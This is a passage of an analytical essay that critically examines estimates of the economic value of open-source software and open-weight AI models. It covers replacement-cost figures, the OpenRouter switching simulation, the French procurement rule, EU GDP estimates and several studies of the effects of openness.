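In the vendor's case, $5 million of the firms' loss is the vendor's profit, so society loses only $2.6 million. The $8.8 trillion estimate corresponds to the bottom row. A firm would pay to rebuild a package on its own only if every other option were worse, so it loses at most the cost of rebuilding, leaving aside the months it would spend waiting for the new code.

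Whitacre makes a similar objection. Companies can build software, borrow it or buy it, and if they could no longer borrow it, vendors would sell it to them. An appendix to the Harvard paper estimates this case by assuming that one firm rebuilds each package and charges for it, and arrives at $177 million. Whitacre calculates that if that figure is right, companies would spend almost nothing extra without open source. But $177 million is less than a twentieth of what it would cost to write the code, so vendors would lose money unless they collected it every year. The figure is probably too low for the same kind of reason that $8.8 trillion is too high, because each rests on one extreme assumption about who would rebuild the software and what they would charge.

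The best-known version of the result is that companies would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source. Whitacre traces the arithmetic to adding $8.8 trillion to the roughly $3.4 trillion companies spent on software in 2020, which makes $12.2 trillion, or about 3.6 times as much. This calculation adds the one-time cost of rebuilding the code to a single year's spending. If the rebuilt code lasted ten years, the extra cost would be $880 billion a year before maintenance, and companies would spend about 1.3 times what they spent in 2020, even if each company rebuilt the code alone.

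Replacement cost also changes for reasons unrelated to usefulness. COCOMO II estimates programming effort from data on projects that people wrote by hand. As AI tools make programming cheaper, the replacement cost of every package falls, even though the package does what it did before.

Neither figure measures the effect of a marginal change in policy. Suppose a government imposed a reporting duty on people who publish code, and 1% of packages were never published as a result. Those packages would account for far less than 1% of the $8.8 trillion total, or $88 billion, because the duty would mostly discourage minor packages with few users. Hoffmann and his co-authors found that 5% of developers had created 96% of the demand-side value. The government would need to know how much users lose after switching to the best available alternatives. The European Commission's estimate of open source's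 contribution to GDP was at least meant to address a question of this kind, because it concerns changes in the amount of open-source work.

### How a software figure entered the argument about AI

In May 2025 the Linux Foundation published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a review of existing evidence commissioned by Meta, which develops the Llama family of open-weight models. Meta's announcement, *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), listed lower costs among the effects of open-source AI. Its evidence was the 3.5-fold figure, which it presented as the increase in companies' spending if open-source software did not exist. A careful reader can tell that the figure concerns software. Meta connects it to AI models only by predicting that open models will save companies even more than traditional open-source software does.

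Nagle, a co-author of the software study, used the figure in a similar way a few days later. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) cites it in a paragraph on why companies choose open-source AI, between a remark about lower price tags and the results of a survey. Nagle does write that the extra spending would be "on software". He also lists a detailed cost comparison of open and proprietary AI among the subjects that still need research, so in mid-2025 he treated the cost advantage of open models as not yet properly measured.

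Other estimates for AI in general have been presented as estimates for open-source AI. A paid message on Axios, Meta's *New research*, credits open-source AI with a projected boost of $90 billion to $150 billion for the construction industry and $40 billion to $70 billion for agriculture. The Linux Foundation report gives those figures for all AI, including closed models. In October 2025, *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025) reported an estimate that AI adoption could raise productivity in some Asia-Pacific economies by up to $3.8 trillion through 2038. Tech Edition's *APEC economies turn to open source AI for sustainable growth* (2025) then stated that open-source AI could generate the $3.8 trillion. To attribute any of that sum to openness, someone would have to estimate how much lower it would be with closed models alone.

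Critics also questioned the purpose of the May report. ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper* quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who said that the Llama models do not qualify as open source and that neither Meta nor the study acknowledges this. The July letter on Microsoft's website also extends a claim about software to models. It says that open-source software gave American engineers "a shared foundation of knowledge" and argues that open weights can do the same. The Linux Foundation's report on contributions, by contrast, applies the estimates only to software.

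The software method would greatly overstate the value of open AI models. Suppose an open-weight model cost $100 million to train and 10,000 companies use it. Its demand-side value would be $1 trillion, the cost of every company training its own. But if the model became unavailable, hardly any of them would do that. Most would switch to another model the same week and pay whatever its provider charges. Valuing open models therefore requires comparing their prices and quality with those of the closed models their users could buy instead.

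### What buyers could save by switching

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, made that comparison using daily usage and prices from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Open models processed about 21% of the tokens but took in about 4% of the money, because their average price, weighted by usage, was $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

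Nagle and Yue then simulated a switch, using the weeks from June to August. For each closed model in each week, they looked for open models that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less per token. If several qualified, they chose one by a fixed rule: the highest score, the lowest price, or the best ratio of score to price. They moved all of the closed model's tokens to the open one and calculated the difference in the bill. They repeated this for four benchmarks:

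- GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.
- MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in 14 subjects.
- LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming competitions.
- LM Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

About 92% of the closed models had an open rival that was cheaper and scored higher on the benchmark in question, and these closed models accounted for 79% of closed tokens. On average across the benchmarks and rules, the switch cut the price of that usage by 71%, from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens, and raised scores by 14%. In one of Nagle and Yue's examples, the Chinese open model Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and 52% on LiveCodeBench, against 67% and 46% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but Qwen had far fewer users.

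The estimate therefore measures a change in spending, with benchmark scores equal or better. Nagle and Yue call this consumer savings and distinguish it from consumer surplus, economists' measure of benefit, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus what they actually pay. The two differ whenever a cheaper product is also worth less to the buyer.

### Whether a higher score means a better product

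The simulation compares models on one benchmark at a time and treats an open model as superior if it scores higher on that benchmark. An open model that leads on science questions but trails on coding counts as the better product in the science calculation, and its weakness appears only in the coding one. A company that uses one model for several kinds of work would need an open model that does better on all of them.

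The gap between benchmark tests and real work matters most in programming, which was the largest use of AI in business. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet accounted for much of the usage that the simulation moves. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 42% of the market for code generation, twice OpenAI's share. Professional programmers mostly change large existing programs, while LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained puzzles. Nagle and Yue mention SWE-bench, which is closer to professional work, but did not use it for matching. Customers who chose Claude for long coding jobs may have been paying for an ability that none of the four benchmarks measured.

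The simulation also assumes that the open model would need as many tokens as the closed one for the same work, which may be wrong. Some models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for every token. If the open replacements needed three times as many tokens, work that used to take a million tokens would cost $1.50 instead of $0.50, and the saving would drop from 71% to 13%. The saving could also be larger than 71%, since some of the closed models reason at length too. Measuring the cost of finished tasks would show the actual saving, but marketplace data do not show which tasks the tokens completed.

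### What continued payment reveals

Most buyers kept paying for closed models even though OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. Nagle and Yue found that open models had 63% to 88% less usage than closed models with similar prices and scores. They do not claim that openness caused this gap, because reputation, reliability and other unmeasured qualities also influence usage.

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. On that reasoning, a company that pays $100,000 for a closed model when an open one costs $29,000 must be getting at least $71,000 worth of something else. For example, switching might cost it $50,000 in engineering and $30,000 a year from less reliable service. Switching would then leave the company $9,000 worse off in the first year, but the simulation would count it as a $71,000 saving. But the inference fails if the buyer has never heard of the open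 model or believes something false about it, so the payment could also be a mistake.

Nagle and Yue accept this and describe their estimate as the implicit value buyers place on whatever the data leave out. They sort the possible explanations into two groups.

| Buyers have reasons that the data do not show | Buyers lack information or misjudge |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks miss qualities such as safety, style or freedom from invented facts | They have not noticed newer, cheaper models |
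| Moving prompts and workflows to another model costs money | Managers feel safer with an established brand |
| An established supplier can be held liable | They think that using an open model exposes their data |
| They want to keep access to several suppliers | They confuse a model's country of origin with the place where it runs |
| They worry about security when a model or its host is foreign | |
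| They use open models for development or late optimisation, not for the first product | |

The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, though each would call for a different response. A government could correct false beliefs cheaply by publishing neutral comparisons. Subsidising new open models would do little for buyers who don't know about existing ones. If buyers have good reasons for their choices, there is no waste to remove.

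Nagle is inclined to think that many buyers overpay. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood quotes him as saying that most organisations need not pay six times as much for a small improvement. Eastwood also reports that the estimated saving excludes switching costs, which vary widely between users and which Nagle considers a valid concern. Menlo's survey of 150 technical leaders suggests that buyers choose models mainly for their quality. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Even when an older model's price fell tenfold, builders moved to the best model available. One respondent had started with Llama and DeepSeek but dropped them because they could not keep up.

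Some of the apparent waste has nothing to do with openness. Nagle and Yue note that part of the closed usage could have moved to newer closed models that were also cheaper and better. If a customer pays $2.00 for an old closed model when a better closed one is available for $0.40 and an equally good open one for $0.20, the simulation records a saving of $1.80, only $0.20 of which is due to openness.

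### Whether prices would hold

The simulation keeps every price fixed while moving most of the market to open models. Moving 79% of closed tokens would roughly quadruple the volume that open models process on OpenRouter. In the short run, the companies that host open models might not have enough chips, and the cheapest hosts would reach capacity first. Nagle and Yue used the lowest price any host offered and found similar results with the median price, but both prices come from a market in which open models handled a minority of usage.

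Competition would keep prices down in the longer run. GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and competed on price and speed. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Closed developers who were losing customers could also cut their prices. Buyers would then save money without switching, partly because of open models, even though usage of those models had not grown.

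It is harder to say who would pay for the next generation of models. The price of an open model covers the cost of running it, and independent hosts usually pay nothing to the developer who trained it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Nagle and Yue call it a puzzle that companies give such models away, and they leave open how the developers recover the expense. Researchers can calculate the savings for a single summer without answering this question, but a government that expects the savings to continue for years has to answer it.

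When buyers save money by switching to open models, sellers of closed models lose revenue. To the extent that closed prices exceed the cost of running the models, the saving is a transfer from sellers to buyers and doesn't make society richer by the same amount. A country that imports its closed models could reasonably count far more of the saving as a gain than the United States could, because much of the $24.8 billion would pass between American companies.

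The prices are now more than a year old. Kimi K3 costs nearly as much as comparable closed models, so the sixfold price gap of summer 2025 no longer applies to the strongest open models of 2026, although cheaper, weaker open models are still available.

### From 1% of the market to all of it

Customers spent about $49 million on OpenRouter during the 14 weeks of the simulation, or $182 million at a yearly rate. The median reduction of 70.6% would save $128 million a year. Nagle and Yue reached $24.8 billion by applying the same percentage to an estimate of $35.1 billion for all spending on model services in 2025.

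They built that total from two of Menlo's figures, $3.5 billion for 2024 and $8.4 billion for the first half of 2025. They assumed that spending grew exponentially, as Ae^(kt), and chose A and k to match both figures. The resulting curve puts spending in the second half of 2025 at $26.7 billion, more than three times the first half. The total depends heavily on the type of curve. In their appendix, a straight line through the same data gives $21.2 billion for the whole year, and a power curve gives $24.9 billion.

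In December, Menlo published its own figure for 2025. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, the firm's annual report on AI in business, put spending on model services at $12.5 billion, about a third of the extrapolated total. The difference may have arisen because Menlo's earlier figure of $8.4 billion was an annual rate but was read as six months of spending. Menlo's July report stated only that spending had jumped from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, while a press release, Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), described enterprise spending "in the first six months of 2025". If companies had spent $8.4 billion by June, they would have spent only $4.1 billion in the second half of the year, even though Menlo saw rapid growth that year. An annual rate of $8.4 billion fits the December figure much better. However, Menlo's survey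 covers only American companies, and its total leaves out what cloud providers earn from serving models, so worldwide spending was higher than $12.5 billion.

OpenAI's revenue provides a rough check on the size of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenAI earned a fifth of its revenue from developers using its API, the interface that lets other software call its models. Its total revenue was running at $10 billion to $12 billion a year in mid-2025, so its API revenue was $2 billion to $2.4 billion. Tully and colleagues put OpenAI's share of companies' spending on models at 27%, which implies a market of $7 billion to $9 billion a year.

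Nagle and Yue got $60.4 billion from the same OpenAI revenue by a different method. They found that OpenRouter handled only 0.3% of OpenAI's API sales and assumed that it handled the same share of every other developer's. But OpenRouter's customers buy an unusual mix of models. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic received about 62% of the money spent there on the ten largest developers' models, and OpenAI received 8%. Tully and colleagues put the two companies' shares of business spending at 40% and 27%. Because OpenAI is underrepresented on OpenRouter, applying its 0.3% share to other developers overestimates the rest of the market.

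The table applies the same 70.6% reduction to each estimate of the market.

| Basis for total 2025 spending | Market | Implied saving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API revenue | $60.4 billion | $42.6 billion |
| Google's published token volumes | $42.7 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Menlo's earlier figures, exponential curve | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Menlo's earlier figures, power curve | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
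| Menlo's earlier figures, straight line | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Menlo's December figure | $12.5 billion | $8.8 billion |

Nagle and Yue present their market totals as order-of-magnitude estimates. This caution is justified because, according to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, four widely cited figures for the wider business AI market in 2025 span a 40-fold range.

It is also uncertain whether the 70.6% figure applies outside OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue argue that the platform's users are more willing than most to try open models, so buyers elsewhere probably overlook even more opportunities. This is plausible for how often people choose open models, but less convincing for the size of the saving, because large companies that deal directly with a developer may pay less than the listed price or have stricter requirements. By late 2025 OpenRouter was a substantial market, processing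 more than a trillion tokens a day compared with about 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's API, according to a16z's *State of AI*. But more data from OpenRouter would not resolve the uncertainty, because its customers chose it for its variety.

### What users would lose without open models

Nagle and Yue also did the opposite calculation, which is the one a government considering a ban needs. In it, everyone who used an open model switches to the cheapest closed model with an equal or better score. Total spending on OpenRouter rose by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Across their $35.1 billion market, that is $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. With Menlo's December figure, it would be about $125 million to $440 million.

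The increase is small because open models had a small share of usage and because closed developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Eastwood's summary for MIT omits this result and reports only the $25 billion. But that figure measures savings that buyers are already free to make and have not made, so a ban would not take them away. A ban would remove the option to switch later, which has some value, but only in proportion to the chance that buyers would eventually have switched.

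In a blog post quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger, Nagle connects the lower figure to his earlier work and suggests that open models are following the pattern of open-source software, which "quietly creates trillions in economic value". But the two estimates are not comparable, because the software estimate assumes that every company would rebuild what it lost, while the AI estimate assumes that every company would buy the cheapest adequate substitute. Most of the gap between $1 billion and $8.8 trillion may come from these different assumptions rather than from any difference between software and AI models.

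The lower figure also excludes models that companies run on their own machines, which OpenRouter's data do not cover, and models that users have fine-tuned. It also doesn't count the knowledge that researchers and rival developers gain from open weights, which Nagle and Yue think may be worth more than the direct savings. Asking users how much money they would accept to give up open models could capture more of the value. Collis and Brynjolfsson, whom Nagle and Yue cite, used a survey to estimate the consumer surplus from AI chatbots at $97 billion, but that figure covers chatbots in general.

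The largest omission may be the effect on closed-model prices, which the reverse calculation holds constant. Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably limit what closed developers can charge, though they cannot rule out other explanations for current prices. If a ban raised closed-model prices by 10%, buyers in a $35.1 billion market would pay about $3.4 billion more, nearly three times the top of the estimated range. The price data cover a single summer, with open models on sale throughout, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a ban would raise prices.

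## Studies that compare outcomes with and without openness

To measure the effects of openness, researchers can compare a country that began to favour open source with neighbours that did not, or the weeks before and after a company released a model's weights. Most studies of this kind concern open-source software, and people in AI policy debates now use their results in place of direct evidence about AI. A few recent studies examine AI models themselves.

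### France's procurement rule

In September 2012 the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, signed Circulaire 5608. It told government departments to consider free and open-source software whenever they bought new technology or substantially revised existing applications. The rule was meant to save money. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) uses it to test whether government demand leads people to write more open-source code.

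Nagle counted commits, the sets of changes that programmers submit to a project, on GitHub, the main website for open-source code. About half of GitHub's users state where they live, so he could total commits by country for each month from 2009 to 2016. A difference-in-differences comparison with 20 other European countries suggested that the rule added at least 50,000 French commits a month. Between 67 and 245 more people a month contributed for the first time. Cautiously assuming that each commit contained one line, Nagle estimated that replacing the extra code would cost about $20 million a year.

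The main estimates compare numbers of commits, not percentage changes, at a time when GitHub was growing fast everywhere. As with the invented voucher regions, equal percentage growth could produce a gap on its own. If activity quadrupled from 20,000 commits a month in France and from 10,000 in the average comparison country, the method would wrongly attribute 30,000 commits a month to the rule. Nagle's second method handles this better by comparing France with a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries. Before the rule, the synthetic France averaged 20,659 commits a month and the real France 20,656. After the rule, the real France had more commits in most months.

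He also looked at Italy, which passed a very similar law in August 2012 that officials largely ignored. Italian commits did not rise detectably, which makes it less likely that a trend common to both countries caused the French increase. But France may have applied its rule because it had a stronger open-source movement, and that movement might have produced more code without the rule.

Nagle's claims about the wider economy are much weaker. He credits the rule with 9% to 18% more IT start-ups a year, 6.6% to 14% more IT jobs, and 5% to 16% fewer software patents. He got the jobs figure by multiplying 883 new contributors a year by 48 to 102 new IT workers per contributor, which gives 42,000 to 90,000 jobs in a workforce of 642,000. If that happened every year from 2013 to 2016, the rule would have added jobs equal to between a quarter and a half of the 2012 workforce. Nagle concedes that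 the ratio may seem very high, but says that GitHub captures only some of the people who took up open source. A simpler explanation is that a growing technology sector produces both new contributors and new jobs. The French government also launched La French Tech, a programme to promote start-ups, in late 2013.

He also reports that the share of companies using open source rose by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points a year. He calculated this range by multiplying the extra commits by an association between commits and use. When he compared company use directly, the estimate for France was negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A government could cite the study as fair evidence that a buying preference increases contributions, but it should not expect the jobs.

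### GitHub activity and new companies

Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) extended the question to the whole world in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*. They found that an increase in a country's GitHub activity is followed by more new technology companies there the next year. In an earlier version with the same title, Nagle and Greenstein (2020) estimated that 1% more commits leads to 0.1% to 0.5% more new technology ventures. In France, which had 229 new IT start-ups in 2012, a 10% rise in commits would mean between two and eleven more.

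Founders often publish code before they register a company. If a tax cut or a surge in investment leads people to plan companies, commits rise this year and start-ups appear next year, even if the commits caused none of them. Counting start-ups a year later therefore does not settle whether the commits or the plans to start companies came first.

Wright and colleagues tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which must influence GitHub activity and affect start-ups only through it. AcaWiki's page on *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* summarises the 2020 version, which covered 199 countries from 2000 to 2016. That version's instruments drew on education, digital skills, internet use, national open-source policies and the GitHub contributions of each country's three largest trading partners. Digital skills and internet access help people found technology companies whether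 or not they use GitHub. Trading partners' contributions look more promising, but a technology boom in the United States would raise American commits and also send customers and investors to the countries that trade with it.

The published abstract says the study "cannot reject a causal interpretation". Such tests usually check whether several instrumental variables give compatible estimates, but instruments that share a flaw can agree on a wrong estimate. The more useful finding may be that open source is associated with more start-ups where people already have the skills to use it, and does not make up for a lack of those skills.

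### The GDP figure

The best-known macroeconomic claim comes from the European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), which predicts that a 10% increase in contributions to open-source code would add 0.4% to 0.6% to the EU's GDP every year and produce more than 600 additional technology start-ups. OpenForum Europe and the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI carried out the work to provide evidence for European open-source policy, according to OpenForum Europe's *Open Source Impact Study*.

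A rough calculation suggests that the estimated 0.4% gain in the EU's GDP from 10% more open-source contributions includes more than the effect of open source. EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, so 10% more contributions would cost about €100 million if costs rose in proportion. A 0.4% gain in GDP would be worth more than €50 billion a year, over 500 times that cost. It is much more plausible that the estimate partly reflects the tendency of prosperous, digitally advanced economies to produce more open-source code.

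Country-level regressions are vulnerable to this reverse causation because growth changes how much code people write. In a growing economy, companies hire more programmers, buy them faster connections and give more of them time to contribute at work. Comparing each country with its own past removes permanent differences, such as language, but not the effect of a boom that raises both commits and GDP. *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software* (Blind and Schubert, 2023), by two of the study's researchers, applies panel cointegration to 32 countries from 2000 to 2018. This method estimates how two upward-trending series move together in the long run, so the direction of causation has to come from theory. GitHub also opened only in 2008, so the figures for earlier years cover only projects that someone later chose to move there.

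Blind and Schubert found that smaller countries' own contributions to open-source code were associated with lower GDP, although they had expected contributing to make countries richer. Growth in the world's stock of open-source code was associated with higher GDP everywhere. They attribute the lower GDP to small countries paying for their contributions while foreign competitors get most of the benefit. They estimate that if no country contributed, the average country's GDP would be 2.2% lower in the long run. By the Commission's figure, a 10% increase in contributions would raise GDP by roughly a fifth to a quarter of that amount. The two estimates measure different things, but it is hard to see how both could be right.

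The two start-up findings also share some of their evidence, so they are not independent results. *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), the full study for the Commission, bases one prediction of new IT start-ups on the 2020 estimates by Wright and her co-authors.

### Evidence from individual firms

Researchers can make many more comparisons with company data than with country data. Singh, Ramasubbu and colleagues (2026), in *Profitability of Open-Source Software Product Development*, followed 977 American technology firms from 2001 to 2025. Of these, 231 began developing products openly on GitHub at different times. Their gross margins rose by 4% to 5% relative to firms that did not, and several methods gave similar results. Part of the gain came from higher revenue per employee, but this effect was clearly positive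 only where outside volunteers did more than about 35% of the work.

The staggered timing helps, because a single boom in the technology industry cannot explain gains that follow each firm's own starting date. But firms choose that date, and a company might open its code in the same year that it moves its products to the cloud, which could also raise its margin. Singh and colleagues also had to drop 66 adopters that lacked enough financial data from before or after they started, and any that failed soon after starting would be among them. Gross margin also leaves out research and development, where American accounting rules put most of the cost of developing software, so margins could improve while total profit did not.

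Firms may gain less from using open-source software than from producing it. Cerquera and Müller (2009) found in *Open Source, ICT Infrastructure and Firm Performance* that German firms became no more productive when they adopted open-source server systems or applications, and less productive when they put open-source operating systems on their PCs. They attribute this to the cost of implementation. In earlier research, Nagle found measurable productivity gains in only about a quarter of firms, those that already had complementary technology and skills.

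### Do software results carry over to AI?

A software result holds for AI only if open weights affect firms and workers the way open code does. Nagle attributes the French jobs to people learning to program in a team by contributing to a shared project, then finding work or starting companies. Few people can help train a large model. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, points out that the cost keeps many organisations from contributing new base models, though a much wider group can share datasets, methods and fine-tuned versions. People also learn from fine-tuning, but nobody can infer from the number of commits in France how many jobs fine-tuning leads to.

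Outsiders also improve open-weight models differently from open-source software. A volunteer who fixes a fault in Linux, the open-source operating system, improves the next update for every user. Nobody can merge many volunteers' edits into a model's weights this way. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, describe a slower, less direct route in which outside developers produce training data, fine-tuning recipes and fault reports, and the model's owner uses them to build its successor. The public gets that improvement only if the owner releases the successor too. The margins that Singh and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for companies that release weights.

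The alternatives to openness also differ between software and AI. A start-up without open-source code would have had to license software or write its own, whereas one without open weights can rent a closed model. Even open models cost money to run, so openness probably lowers the cost of starting a company by less in AI than it did in software. But a start-up can modify open weights far more freely than a rented model and keep its data in-house, and for some businesses these advantages will matter more than price.

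Other findings about open-source software apply better to AI models. Anyone can use open weights that someone else paid for, just as with code, so Blind and Schubert's result is a reason for a small country to be cautious about funding a national open model. Teaching its firms to use existing models might do more good. The repeated finding that gains depend on skills also seems likely to hold, because running and adapting a model takes at least as much expertise as installing a database. The software studies are better evidence of who benefits from openness than of how large the benefits are.

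### LLaMA and the activity of researchers

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers. The weights leaked to the public a week later. Habibi studied how the activity of language-model researchers changed, comparing about 6,400 people who had contributed code to research papers on such models with about 4,800 contributors to popular GitHub projects outside AI. He excluded Meta staff. He used an event study to estimate the gap between the groups in each of 21 weeks, and a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the average gap before and after the release.

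The language-model researchers' activity dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi's estimates of the increase range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period.

These percentages are averages of each person's change relative to their own earlier activity, which gives a lot of weight to people who were barely active before. Someone who made one contribution in the ten weeks before the release and one a week afterwards counts as a 900% increase. In raw numbers, Habibi found 0.78 more contributions per person per week. He also ran a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, and reports an effect of 1.13. If that figure is a ratio, as its small margin of error suggests, activity rose by only 13%.

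GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model, came out on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi therefore repeated the analysis with daily data that stopped just before GPT-4's release, and still found a significant though smaller increase. This window is too short to show whether the increase lasted, and it includes 1 March, when OpenAI gave outside developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. Language-model researchers were already becoming more active relative to the comparison group before LLaMA appeared. Adjusting for a steady trend hardly changed the results, but that adjustment does not account for the accelerating interest in language models that spring. Programmers outside AI are also a poor guide to what AI researchers would have done without LLaMA.

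How Habibi chose the researchers may matter even more. He collected the papers in January 2024. If his group includes people whose first language-model paper appeared after LLaMA, some of the rise comes from selecting people who were about to become more active.

Habibi writes that limits in the data and method "prevent strong causal claims", and he had no information on which researchers used LLaMA. He aimed to show that an open release can stimulate research, not to measure the size of the effect, and he thinks a causal reading is plausible because the increase persisted across so many checks. Even if the release caused the increase, the study compares LLaMA's release with no release, not with an equally good closed model, and more code on GitHub does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

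### Bond yields and the problem of the frontier

A comparison of open and closed releases is also a comparison of weaker and stronger models, because companies do not choose at random which models to open. In a separate analysis of 86 models, Habibi found that a developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every ten points by which the model beat the best open one on MMLU, a 100-point test of general knowledge. Chinese labs also release weights more often than American ones, so the comparison is partly between countries too.

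Björkegren faced both problems in his study of bond yields. His regressions, which account for releases that fall close together, show larger movements than the simple medians. Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The combined effect of the two kinds of release was close to zero.

He then checked whether the pattern was better explained by the model's benchmark score, its distance from the best model then available, or whether forecasters had moved their expected date for human-level AI. Among the open releases, he also compared Chinese models with others. None of these comparisons showed a consistent difference. This is some evidence that openness matters separately, but dividing 23 open releases by country leaves groups so small that even a large difference could go unnoticed.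 Benchmark scores may also miss whatever makes a model important to investors.

The size of the movements is a further reason for caution. If each closed release lowered yields by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points and the effects lasted, the 24 in his sample would have lowered yields by three to four points in under three years. The open releases would have raised them by almost as much. Long-term yields were about 4% to 5%, so AI announcements would be one of the strongest influences on the bond market. Some of the movement probably has other causes. Even a real effect would not show which policy a government should choose, because investors' reasons remain unknown.

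### What economic models assume

Researchers can also build a mathematical model of how companies and their customers make decisions, then use data to set some of its quantities. Jamison and Yu did this for 95 open AI models released by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. They scored each AI model's openness from 0 to 1, based on its weights, licence, data, architecture, and how freely people can fine-tune and run it. They measured adoption by the number of developers who built on each AI model each month on Hugging Face.

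More open models attracted more developers, but the advantage shrank as models got better. With quality *q* also on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect of openness on adoption is

**6.45 − 14.92 × q**

The effect of openness is 3.93 for the median model, which has a quality of 0.169. Fully opening one of the six components, such as the training data, raises the openness score by a sixth, which would nearly double the ratio of developers who choose the model to developers who choose none of the models in the sample. The effect becomes negative above a quality of about 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because the best models need so much computing power that few developers can run them, however open they are.

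They conclude that short-term benefits cover less than half the cost of openness to a company, so companies that open their models must be doing so for long-term reasons. Outside developers help improve the next model, which then attracts more developers. This conclusion depends on both estimates and assumptions.

| Element of Jamison and Yu's model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| More openness attracts more developers | Estimated from 475 monthly observations |
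| A hundred more developers raise the next model's quality by 0.05 | Estimated from 62 pairs of successive models |
| Companies settle on openness before short-term changes in demand | Assumed, because training and safety work take months |
| The potential market is 1.5 times the number of developers observed | Assumed |
| Openness costs more as a model nears the frontier | Assumed, with the amounts set to match companies' actual choices |
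| The value of improving a future model rises in proportion to its quality | Assumed |

Jamison and Yu chose figures for the cost of openness that make the companies' decisions look sensible, rather than observing that cost. They attribute any cost that short-term benefits don't cover to a long-term motive. A company that releases weights for prestige, to attract staff or to please its government would look the same in this model. The timing assumption rules out a reaction to a sudden fad, but a company may know months in advance that a model will be popular for reasons no benchmark captures, and plan its openness accordingly. Since every model in the sample is open to some degree, the results also cannot show what would happen if a government forced developers to close their models completely.

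*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical analysis and does not estimate effects from data. It examines a rule like the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, under which a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source. In the analysis, one company builds a general model and chooses how open to make it, and another adapts it for a particular use. If the model is less open than the regulator requires, the first company pays a penalty, which represents the cost of complying with the rules for closed models.

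If the threshold is 0.6, a company that would choose an openness of 0.5 without regulation may open its model a little further to avoid the penalty. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.9, the company may prefer to pay the penalty and go back to 0.5, so the stricter definition of openness produces a less open model. Whether this happens depends on the penalty and the model's initial quality. Companies with strong models gain more from selling access and tend to stay closed.

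The argument is useful to anyone drafting a definition, but its numbers come from assumed formulas. For instance, revenue equals the model's performance, and the cost of adapting a model rises with the square of the improvement. Different assumptions can reverse the conclusion about openness. Qiu and colleagues cite related work by Xu and others in which partial openness leaves developers and consumers worse off than no openness, because the first firms to adapt a model hold back improvements that later rivals could exploit.

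### Comparisons that would isolate openness

To measure the effect of openness itself, researchers need cases in which access to a model changes but the model stays the same. Licence changes can provide such cases, though not always. The first LLaMA allowed only non-commercial use, and Llama 2 allowed most commercial use five months later, but Llama 2 was also a newer model. A better test would be a developer relaxing the licence on weights it had already published, giving companies a right that universities already had. If the number of new products based on the model then rose by 60% among companies while university projects rose by 10%, the difference of 50 percentage points would be an estimate of the licence change's effect, assuming both would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

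Several such changes on different dates would be better than one, because a general surge of interest in AI could not explain a jump after each of them. Researchers would have to avoid using firms that gained access early as a comparison group for later ones, because the early firms may still be changing. Singh and colleagues used methods designed for this problem.

Some licences also restrict use by location. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images, released in September 2024, excluded companies based in the European Union. Comparing European firms that work with images to similar firms elsewhere, before and after that date, could show what the European firms lost by being excluded. But the EU's AI Act was coming into force at the same time and may have discouraged them anyway.

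The most relevant evidence for a government considering a ban would come from the unexpected withdrawal of an open model. Suppose a court orders a download platform to remove a model because of a copyright dispute unrelated to the model's quality or safety. Firms that had planned to use it would have to find something else, and researchers could track their costs, their products and how many of them switched to closed models. Copies already in private hands would keep working, so the study would understate the loss from a ban that everyone obeyed, but it might be quite a good guide to a real ban, which some people would probably ignore.

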